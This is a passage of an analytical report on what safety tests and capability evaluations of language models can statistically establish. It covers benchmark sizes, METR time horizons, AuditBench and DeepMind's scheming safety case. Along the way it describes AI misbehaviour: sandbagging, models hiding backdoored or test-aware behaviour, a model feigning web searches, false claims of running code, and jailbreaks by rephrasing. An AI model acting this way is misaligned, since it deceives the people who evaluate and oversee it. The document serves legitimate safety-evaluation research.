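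The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also warn that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

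### How each kind of evidence fails

The main objection to an unguaranteed estimate is that it can fail when a model behaves unusually. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker who finds a language that neither filter understands can get every request through. The estimate fails because it assumes the misses are independent, while the attacker looks for requests that both filters miss. Extrapolation has a similar weakness, since a model that misbehaves only after a secret password could produce ordinary scores on every request in the sample.

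Wu and Hilton suggest a partial solution for models that behave well only during tests. Testers could define a range of inputs so wide that every situation the model might meet has some chance of appearing, and estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across that range. The estimator would still have to detect the effect of whatever triggers the behaviour, and Wu and Hilton's tests covered only single-token outputs from small models.

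Defenders of estimates can reply that guarantees depend on assumptions too. Bengio and colleagues' bound requires the true theory to be on the list, and a Guaranteed Safe AI certificate requires a world model that includes the danger. If nobody has thought of the password, it may be missing from both the list and the world model. But a guarantee comes with the conditions under which it holds, so a critic knows what to attack. Heuristic estimates would have this advantage only if researchers recorded every independence assumption they made.

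Estimates also depend on the inputs that researchers choose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model gives an extremely long or repetitive answer to an artificially generated prompt. The estimates changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts differently, so they present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in real use.

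A loose guarantee often leaves the real decision to unstated judgement. In the example with three theories, the guaranteed bound on harm was 80% and the weighted average was about 1%. An operator who goes ahead despite the bound must have decided that theory C is too implausible to matter. That may be right, but nobody has written the judgement down or checked whether similar judgements had been right. An estimate of 1% makes the judgement explicit, and later events can provide evidence against it.

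Someone who puts validity first can answer that the operator should have obeyed the bound, which is reasonable if an error would be catastrophic and waiting would do little harm. But users have a strong reason to switch off a guardrail that blocks nearly everything, and the bound no longer protects anyone once they do.

An operator can use both the estimate and the guaranteed bound. If the operator's limit is 5%, a guaranteed bound of 3% would be enough to proceed, and an estimate of 20% would be a good reason to stop. If the estimate is 1% and the bound is 80%, the choice depends on how far the operator can trust the estimate.

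### What record an estimate needs

A record of past forecasts can turn an estimate into a statistical guarantee, by the same reasoning as conformal prediction. Among the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the largest underestimate was by a factor of 21. If the next forecast is exchangeable with those 20, there is at least a 20 in 21 chance (about 95%) that the true rate will be no more than 21 times the forecast. A forecast of 2 cases per 100,000 would then support an upper limit of 42 per 100,000. This limit is informative for a developer who can tolerate 100 cases per 100,000, but not for one who can tolerate only 10.

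Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption here. All 20 forecasts concerned one model and came from one simulation, so a single fault could have affected many of them. A new model with new tools may also behave differently, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. A record covering many releases and several developers would be more convincing.

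Forecasters also need to commit to their forecasts before they know the results. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the data on real use, but those forecasts included a method change made after the model's release. The record should include every forecast, show underestimates separately, and compare the method with a simple rule such as "no change". Without that comparison, a forecaster could look accurate merely because most rates hardly change.

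The track record must also come from cases similar to those in the claim. Success in forecasting behaviours that occur once in 10,000 conversations is weak evidence that a method can forecast those that occur once in a billion. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they did not study changes in the kind of requests people make. A developer could extend the record gradually by forecasting from 1,000 requests to a million and checking the result before relying on a forecast for a billion.

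Few records of this kind exist. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as "still in its infancy". A record of real catastrophes would come too late, so researchers have to test their methods on harmless rare events whose frequency they can measure, as Wu and Hilton did. Even a long record of accurate forecasts wouldn't rule out a model that behaves well only until it has more power, because every forecast of good behaviour would come true until then.

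## What does a test that finds no harm establish?

In most safety tests, testers send a model a set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. When they find none, they can calculate an upper limit on how often the model gives harmful answers to requests of that kind.

Suppose the model answers harmfully with probability p, and the testers send n independent requests. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

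(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which rearranges to p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A test that finds no harm in n independent trials sets a 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harm. If the true rate were above that limit, finding no harm would have been less than 5% likely. When n is more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Requests, all answered harmlessly | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
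|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

The limit is valid for every n, including 1. A developer who asks one question and gets a harmless answer can correctly report with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Even if a model gives harmless answers to all 520 requests in the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the limit would still allow about 5,700 harmful answers a day if the model received a million similar requests daily.

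The guarantee also assumes that the developer reports the test whatever the result. A model whose true rate is 0.57% has a 5% chance of showing no harm in 520 requests. A developer who ran 14 fresh tests of that size would have a better than even chance of at least one clean result.

### How far a clean result can move the odds

To decide how much a clean result should change their minds, reviewers need a likelihood ratio, and therefore two harm rates to compare:

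likelihood ratio = ((1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

Kaur gives the example of a dangerous rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. A dangerous model would pass 520 prompts cleanly 59% of the time, and an acceptable one 77% of the time, so a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.77. A reviewer who began at a 50% chance of danger should end at 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts cut the odds of danger tenfold.

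Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. The most reassuring result from a fixed set of prompts is zero harmful answers, so the number of prompts sets the ceiling. The table shows how many independent prompts each claim requires, assuming that all the answers are harmless and that an acceptable model gives harmful answers at half the dangerous rate.

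| Claim | Dangerous rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a 95% upper limit | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
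| The odds of danger fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, finding no harm can't even halve the odds that a model is dangerous when a dangerous model would cause that harm less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Nobody has measured which harms are this rare, so we don't know which ones the argument applies to.

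The table shows what a clean result would establish, but an acceptable model may seldom produce one. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would pass 458 prompts without a failure only 10% of the time, and 915 only 1% of the time. A regulator who required 915 clean answers would therefore block nearly every such model along with the dangerous ones. A better test would use more prompts and allow a few failures.

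A single harmful answer can be reassuring if a higher rate of harm would have produced more. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers and a model with a 0.5% rate about three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer favours the higher rate, under which it is 1.54 times as likely. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce a particular output, but no number of clean answers can rule that out.

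### The choice of acceptable rate

Kaur's table assumes that an acceptable model causes half as much harm as a dangerous one. Other assumptions give very different results. Here the dangerous rate is always 0.1%:

| Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 0.63 | 2,558 |
| 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
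| 0.09% | 0.95 | 23,004 |

A clean result is most informative when an acceptable model never causes harm. The likelihood ratio is then the chance that a dangerous model would pass. For 520 prompts this is 0.59, so a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is dangerous, whatever harm rate counts as acceptable. But a developer who wanted a clean result to look strong could still halve the number of prompts needed for a tenfold shift in those odds by assuming that acceptable models never cause harm.

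The results also depend on what the judge counts as harmful. If the judge includes borderline answers, the rates go up and fewer prompts are needed to find harm, but the claim then covers borderline answers too. A judge who overlooks harm lowers the rates, so more prompts are needed. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, 520 clean verdicts support an upper limit of about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge affects scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

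Testers can also learn more from each answer by grading its severity. The method that Eshra and colleagues used for extremely long answers finds the prompts that produce the longest answers, searches near them for prompts that produce even longer ones, and repeats. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, five stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but it works only if searching near prompts that produce moderately bad answers leads to prompts that produce terrible ones. Length meets this condition, but harm triggered by a secret password might not.

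### Why success at provoking harm is the wrong measure

Red-teamers usually adapt each prompt to the model's last answer. Because the prompts in such a campaign aren't independent, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. To repeat the trial, a different tester has to start again without knowing what the previous one learned.

A campaign can be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. If the harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match one clean run of the discriminating campaign in the table below. Success against dangerous models alone reveals little, as these invented cases from Kaur show:

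| Procedure | Success against dangerous models | Success against acceptable models | Clean runs | Evidence of safety | Chance that an acceptable model passes every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 bits | 77% |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 90% |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 5 | 15.85 bits | 59% |
| Indiscriminate campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 0.008% |

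Five clean runs of the indiscriminate campaign provide less evidence than one clean run of the discriminating campaign, and an acceptable model would pass all five only about once in 13,000 attempts.

### Positive controls and false alarms

To measure how often a test detects dangerous models, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous property. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

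Without this check, researchers can collect thousands of answers and learn nothing. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. They also trained five well-behaved models for comparison, then tried ten attacks on all ten models. They collected 100 answers from each model under each attack, or 10,000 in total. The misbehaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in both groups, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

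A different test did separate the groups. Kane and colleagues trained each model on examples of the misbehaviour while letting only a small share of its parameters change. Models that already had the hidden behaviour picked it up faster. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim falsely that it had run code. But testers must choose a particular behaviour to test for, and the researchers haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

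*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models as positive controls, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat tools, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Even if such an investigator never raised a false alarm, a single run that found nothing would cut the odds of a hidden behaviour by a factor of only 1.6 with the ordinary tools and 2.4 with the best one.

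Repeating the audit would help less than these averages suggest, because the investigator tends to miss the same behaviours each time. With ordinary tools, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Ten runs that found neither behaviour could rule out the first quite convincingly but still leave real doubt about the second.

A positive control can itself be faulty. For their experiments, Kane and colleagues used only the seven AuditBench models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly compared with the original model. A control may also be easier to catch than the model under test. If the real model behaves better when it detects a test and the control doesn't, the test will look more sensitive than it is.

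The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, because testers need models they know are acceptable. AuditBench doesn't provide this rate, since its investigator has to make ten guesses about every model and all the models are hiding something. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) measured both rates for a method of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. With the threshold set to flag 10% of 171 genuine models, the method caught between 18% and 100% of the sandbagging runs, depending on the type of sandbagging. At an 18% detection rate, passing the check cuts the odds of sandbagging by a factor of only 1.1.

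Testers who can't estimate the false-alarm rate can conservatively assume a high one. If a campaign catches 90% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on at most half of acceptable ones, a clean run provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

### Three ways a large sample misleads

**Similar prompts.** Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size:

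effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, so the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation, and recommends modeling the correlation statistically for the final figure.

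In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by meaning in four sets of attacks on language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set, correcting for this shrank the gap between two models' scores from ten percentage points to two.

The effect can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has roughly 5,000 questions, but they follow so few underlying rules that they provide only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that even the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when all the prompts come from a handful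 of sources.

Asking the same question repeatedly measures a model's response to it more accurately, but doesn't widen the range of questions tested. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts.

The upper limit applies only to requests like those in the test, which may differ from those in real use. If a model refused every harmful request in English but complied with every one in Welsh, an English benchmark of any size would find no harm.

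Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real users. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with each other but only 0.055 with the real requests. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because most real users aren't attackers and a benchmark of attacks should differ from ordinary conversations. No large public collection of real attacks exists to compare the benchmarks with.

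Williams and colleagues tested more directly whether test results predict how models behave in real use. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For types of prohibited content whose rates changed by at least half between releases, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

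Even when a test measures refusals accurately, the amount of harm depends on how often people make each kind of request. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) estimate failures in real use by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate. Hateful requests are also nearly three times as common, so the estimated number of failures is about six times as high for hate as for self-harm.

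A model can pass a public benchmark because its developer trained it to refuse the benchmark's wording, yet still comply when the same request is put in other words. Attackers have got past such refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or presenting it as role-play. Testers can look for this weakness by comparing results on attacks the developer knows about with results on kinds of attack it hasn't seen.

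A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but doesn't establish that it always acts on it.

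If a model did follow a rule of behaving well whenever it detected a test, all its answers would depend on that one rule. The correlation between them would be 1, and so would the effective sample size of the whole benchmark. The upper limit would be back at 95%, however many prompts the testers used.

### How the costs of error set the threshold

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds of danger are below 1/L. The test multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so it must give

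likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × odds of danger before the test)

Suppose a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a wrong delay and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. To justify release, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. Under Kaur's assumption about acceptable models, reaching that ratio requires 915 clean prompts for a dangerous rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

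The number of clean prompts needed also depends on the regulator's initial estimate of the chance of danger. For a dangerous rate of 0.1%, a regulator who starts at 10% needs 4,813 clean prompts, while one who starts at 90% needs 13,595. A developer could therefore reduce the required testing by arguing for a low starting estimate, so somebody else should probably choose it.

A cost ratio of 100 is hard to reconcile with the assumption that acceptable models cause half as much harm as dangerous ones. If damage is proportional to the harm rate, releasing a model with a rate of 0.1% does only twice the damage of releasing one with a rate of 0.05%, so it would make little sense to treat the first as a disaster and the second as fine. A regulator could avoid this problem by working out the rate at which a model's harms equal its benefits, and then asking for evidence that the true rate is well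 below it.

### How far published benchmarks fall short

Kaur calculated what eight published test suites could show, given their sizes. If a dangerous model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a suite needs at least 299 prompts to keep the model's chance of passing below 5%, and seven of the eight are that large. None is large enough to do this for a rate of 0.1%. A dangerous model with that lower rate would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions, 12% of the time.

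Comparing two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model. The eight suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that fall. These figures depend only on the size of each suite and the assumed harm rates, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. The largest consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the smallest measures how often models refuse harmless requests.

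Yu and colleagues reviewed the design of 210 safety benchmarks. They classified them by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative:

- 81% test only for risks that researchers had already identified.
- 79% use the share of passes or failures as their main or only measure.
- 89% use a fixed set of data.
- 68% test single exchanges instead of longer conversations.
- 34% specify which risks they leave out.

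A pass rate is a good starting point for an upper limit if it is reported with its uncertainty. 94% of the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer, and most give a single figure without an interval. Pass rates also treat all failures alike. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those justify their scale.

Fixed data make models easier to compare, but also make it easier for developers to train for the test. The focus on known risks is harder to correct, because testers can't build a positive control for a danger nobody has thought of.

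Developers' reports often leave out basic counts. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Without the number of trials, a reader who learns that a model produced no harmful answers can't tell whether the upper limit on its harm rate is 95% or 0.003%.

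## What do developers' capability evaluations rule out?

A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be able to carry one out. Developers therefore run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, when testers do all they can to help it. Success shows that the model can do at least that much, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been set up badly by the testers.

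A model's successes in an evaluation put a lower bound on what it can do. To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs an upper bound, because it has to know that the model can't do anything worse than the evaluation showed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can supply only the lower bound, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full ability.

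Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The 5% figure was accurate for the original setup, but it understated what the model could do by a factor of at least 14.

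### The assumptions behind an upper bound

A model's failure on a test can still be evidence that it lacks a capability if some further assumptions hold. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what developers have to assume, including that their tests bring out the model's full abilities. For misuse, testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers could. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model on the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it. For a model that acts on its own, there is no attacker to outperform, so testers would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do.

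Being able to do the test tasks must also be necessary for carrying out the threat. If every route to a weapon requires a certain laboratory skill, a model that lacks the skill can't provide any of them. A single overlooked route that doesn't require the skill would make this inference invalid, and a model might find routes that people wouldn't.

Finally, the model must not be underperforming on purpose. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. Testers can also train a model on correct answers to bring out an ability it is hiding, but this works only for tasks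 whose answers people already know.

If a reviewer gives each of these three assumptions a 90% chance of holding and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 73%.

### When tests become too easy

Failure on an easy task is the best evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that can't write a ten-line program almost certainly can't run a hacking campaign, but one that fails to break into a well-defended bank might still be able to break into a hospital. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and failing the remaining hard tests rules out less.

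Anthropic's system card, released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, reports that the model had passed most of the company's automated tests of autonomous AI research, so the tests no longer helped to rule out the next level of capability. In one test, the model used an experimental scaffold to make a program run 427 times as fast, exceeding the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. With the standard setup, the model achieved less than half of the 427-fold speed-up.

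Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. People who use a model every day see much more of its work than a benchmark covers, but these 16 also worked for the company selling it. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

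The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

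Early-warning thresholds are supposed to give developers time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning signs and the dangerous ability could appear together, for instance if both depend on the same underlying skill. Even if the signs come first, they help only if someone can detect them.

METR has responded with harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November, and the rest of its title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks need judgement. In one, models designed evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring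 philosophical arguments.

These failures are informative because choosing what to test is part of AI research. But they don't rule out a large speed-up from models that write the code while people choose the questions.

### Safeguards against dangers that nobody has shown

Some developers have treated a model as dangerous because they couldn't show that it wasn't. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and with filters to stop it from helping people make biological and other weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model was capable enough to require these measures under its own policy. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model was that capable.

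In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The Claude 4 system card treats this result as too close to the danger level to rule out that the model had reached it. Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level anyway.

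Both companies in effect treated the model as dangerous unless tests showed it was safe, so an inconclusive test still led them to adopt safeguards. The drawback is that the filters block legitimate questions from biologists. Outsiders can't infer from the safeguards that the model is dangerous, and a company that has already adopted them has less reason to pay for a larger trial to find out whether it is.

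The safety claim then depends on whether the safeguards work, which requires separate evidence. The blog post on Anthropic's August report says the company disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. As a result, the company's rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons got worse.

### A trial that found no significant effect

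Drafting a plan is easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the research organisation Active Site tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

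| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.2 | 0.97 to 1.6 |
| Succeeded at a typical task (pooled estimate) | – | – | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Active Site estimated the last interval with a statistical model that combines the tasks. The other two come from applying a standard approximation to the counts.

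None of these differences is statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. Only four people with AI and five without completed the main sequence, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by nearly four-fifths or almost tripling it. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance would have required roughly 320 people in each group.

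The trial rules out a tenfold increase in completions from the models of mid-2025, because an effect that large would have been obvious. It provides much weaker evidence against a doubling, which some people may consider unacceptable. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and suggests a modest benefit, but Active Site calculated it after seeing the results.

The trial also measured what novices got out of the models, which may be less than a trained user would get. Stronger models were available by the time the results appeared.

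### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

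METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite's many shorter tasks limit how low the horizon could be, but almost nothing limits how high it could be, because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026).

The estimate also moves with choices that an analyst could reasonably make:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizon |
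|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 12.0 to 7.2 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30% (anywhere from 0 to 60%) |
| Allow for people who tried a task and failed | Horizons rise by 28–47% |

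In the second row, a model with more successes gets a shorter horizon because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. A few failures on trivial tasks force it to slope gently, which also raises the predicted success on very long tasks. The result in the first row comes mostly from four public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time and its predecessor 50% or less. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

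The last row comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which also found that an error shared by all the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress is more certain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

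With intervals this wide, the measure can't distinguish the strongest models from one another. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted in April 2026 that Anthropic's next leading model would score significantly higher than Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6, however good it was. It also cites a task outside METR's suite, in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that the research group Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. One success doesn't establish a 50% horizon, but it shows that the model could sometimes complete tasks far longer than any METR had given it.

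Even a precise time horizon wouldn't be an upper limit on the length of tasks a model can complete. Opus 4.6 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, it has a one in three chance of completing a 40-hour task. An attacker who could make five independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

A horizon for software tasks also does not carry over to other work. In an earlier note, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

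Before its November update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The update added much longer tasks, which should help to limit the upper end of the estimates. But few people will spend weeks on a test task, so analysts may have to estimate how long such tasks take people. In the older task suite, one in five of these time estimates was off by more than a factor of four.

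### Six weaknesses in a case against scheming

Google DeepMind made a more ambitious argument from tests its model failed, that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, so lacking either would rule it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both.

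Barrett and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists six weaknesses in this evidence:

1. The model may have underperformed on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this but used no method to exclude it.
2. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file. The suite amounts to about three separate tests.
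3. Only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support, and two others are weak evidence against the claim. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.
4. Testing behaviour can't demonstrate the failure rates of around one in a billion that engineers expect of systems that could cause severe harm. A sufficiently stealthy model would also defeat any test of stealth.
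5. The tests record actions, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and doesn't act on it.
6. DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that they are enough for a claim this serious.

The first three are faults in this set of tests, and DeepMind could reduce them with better tests. The last three would apply to almost any safety case that relies on behaviour, so they are criticisms of the method more than of DeepMind. The fourth also depends on how demanding the standard should be. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which starts at losses of $1 billion or about 100 deaths.

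Barrett and colleagues also question whether a model would need the stealth that the tests measured to cause harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything. This undermines DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled deceivers from causing severe harm. If a harmful change can get through without much stealth, a model's failure on stealth tests rules out less than DeepMind supposed.

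The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe, so their account may be one-sided. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on release or meant it only as research, and they noted that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They still judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use.

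### Would a deceptive model have produced the same report?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more general doubt about the Claude 4 system card. The card describes many tests for deception and hidden goals, with mostly reassuring results. Nostalgebraist asked whether Anthropic would have seen the same results if the model had been deceptive. If so, the likelihood ratio for the whole document is close to 1.

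Two kinds of bad model might pass a developer's tests. One can detect when it is being tested and behaves well until release. The other has learned to behave well only in the situations that the tests cover. The second kind is a particular worry if developers test many versions of a model during training and keep adjusting it until it passes. Suppose a bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck. A single pass would then be fairly good evidence, but a developer who tried ten such versions would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that passed. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught more recent models to game the alignment benchmarks.

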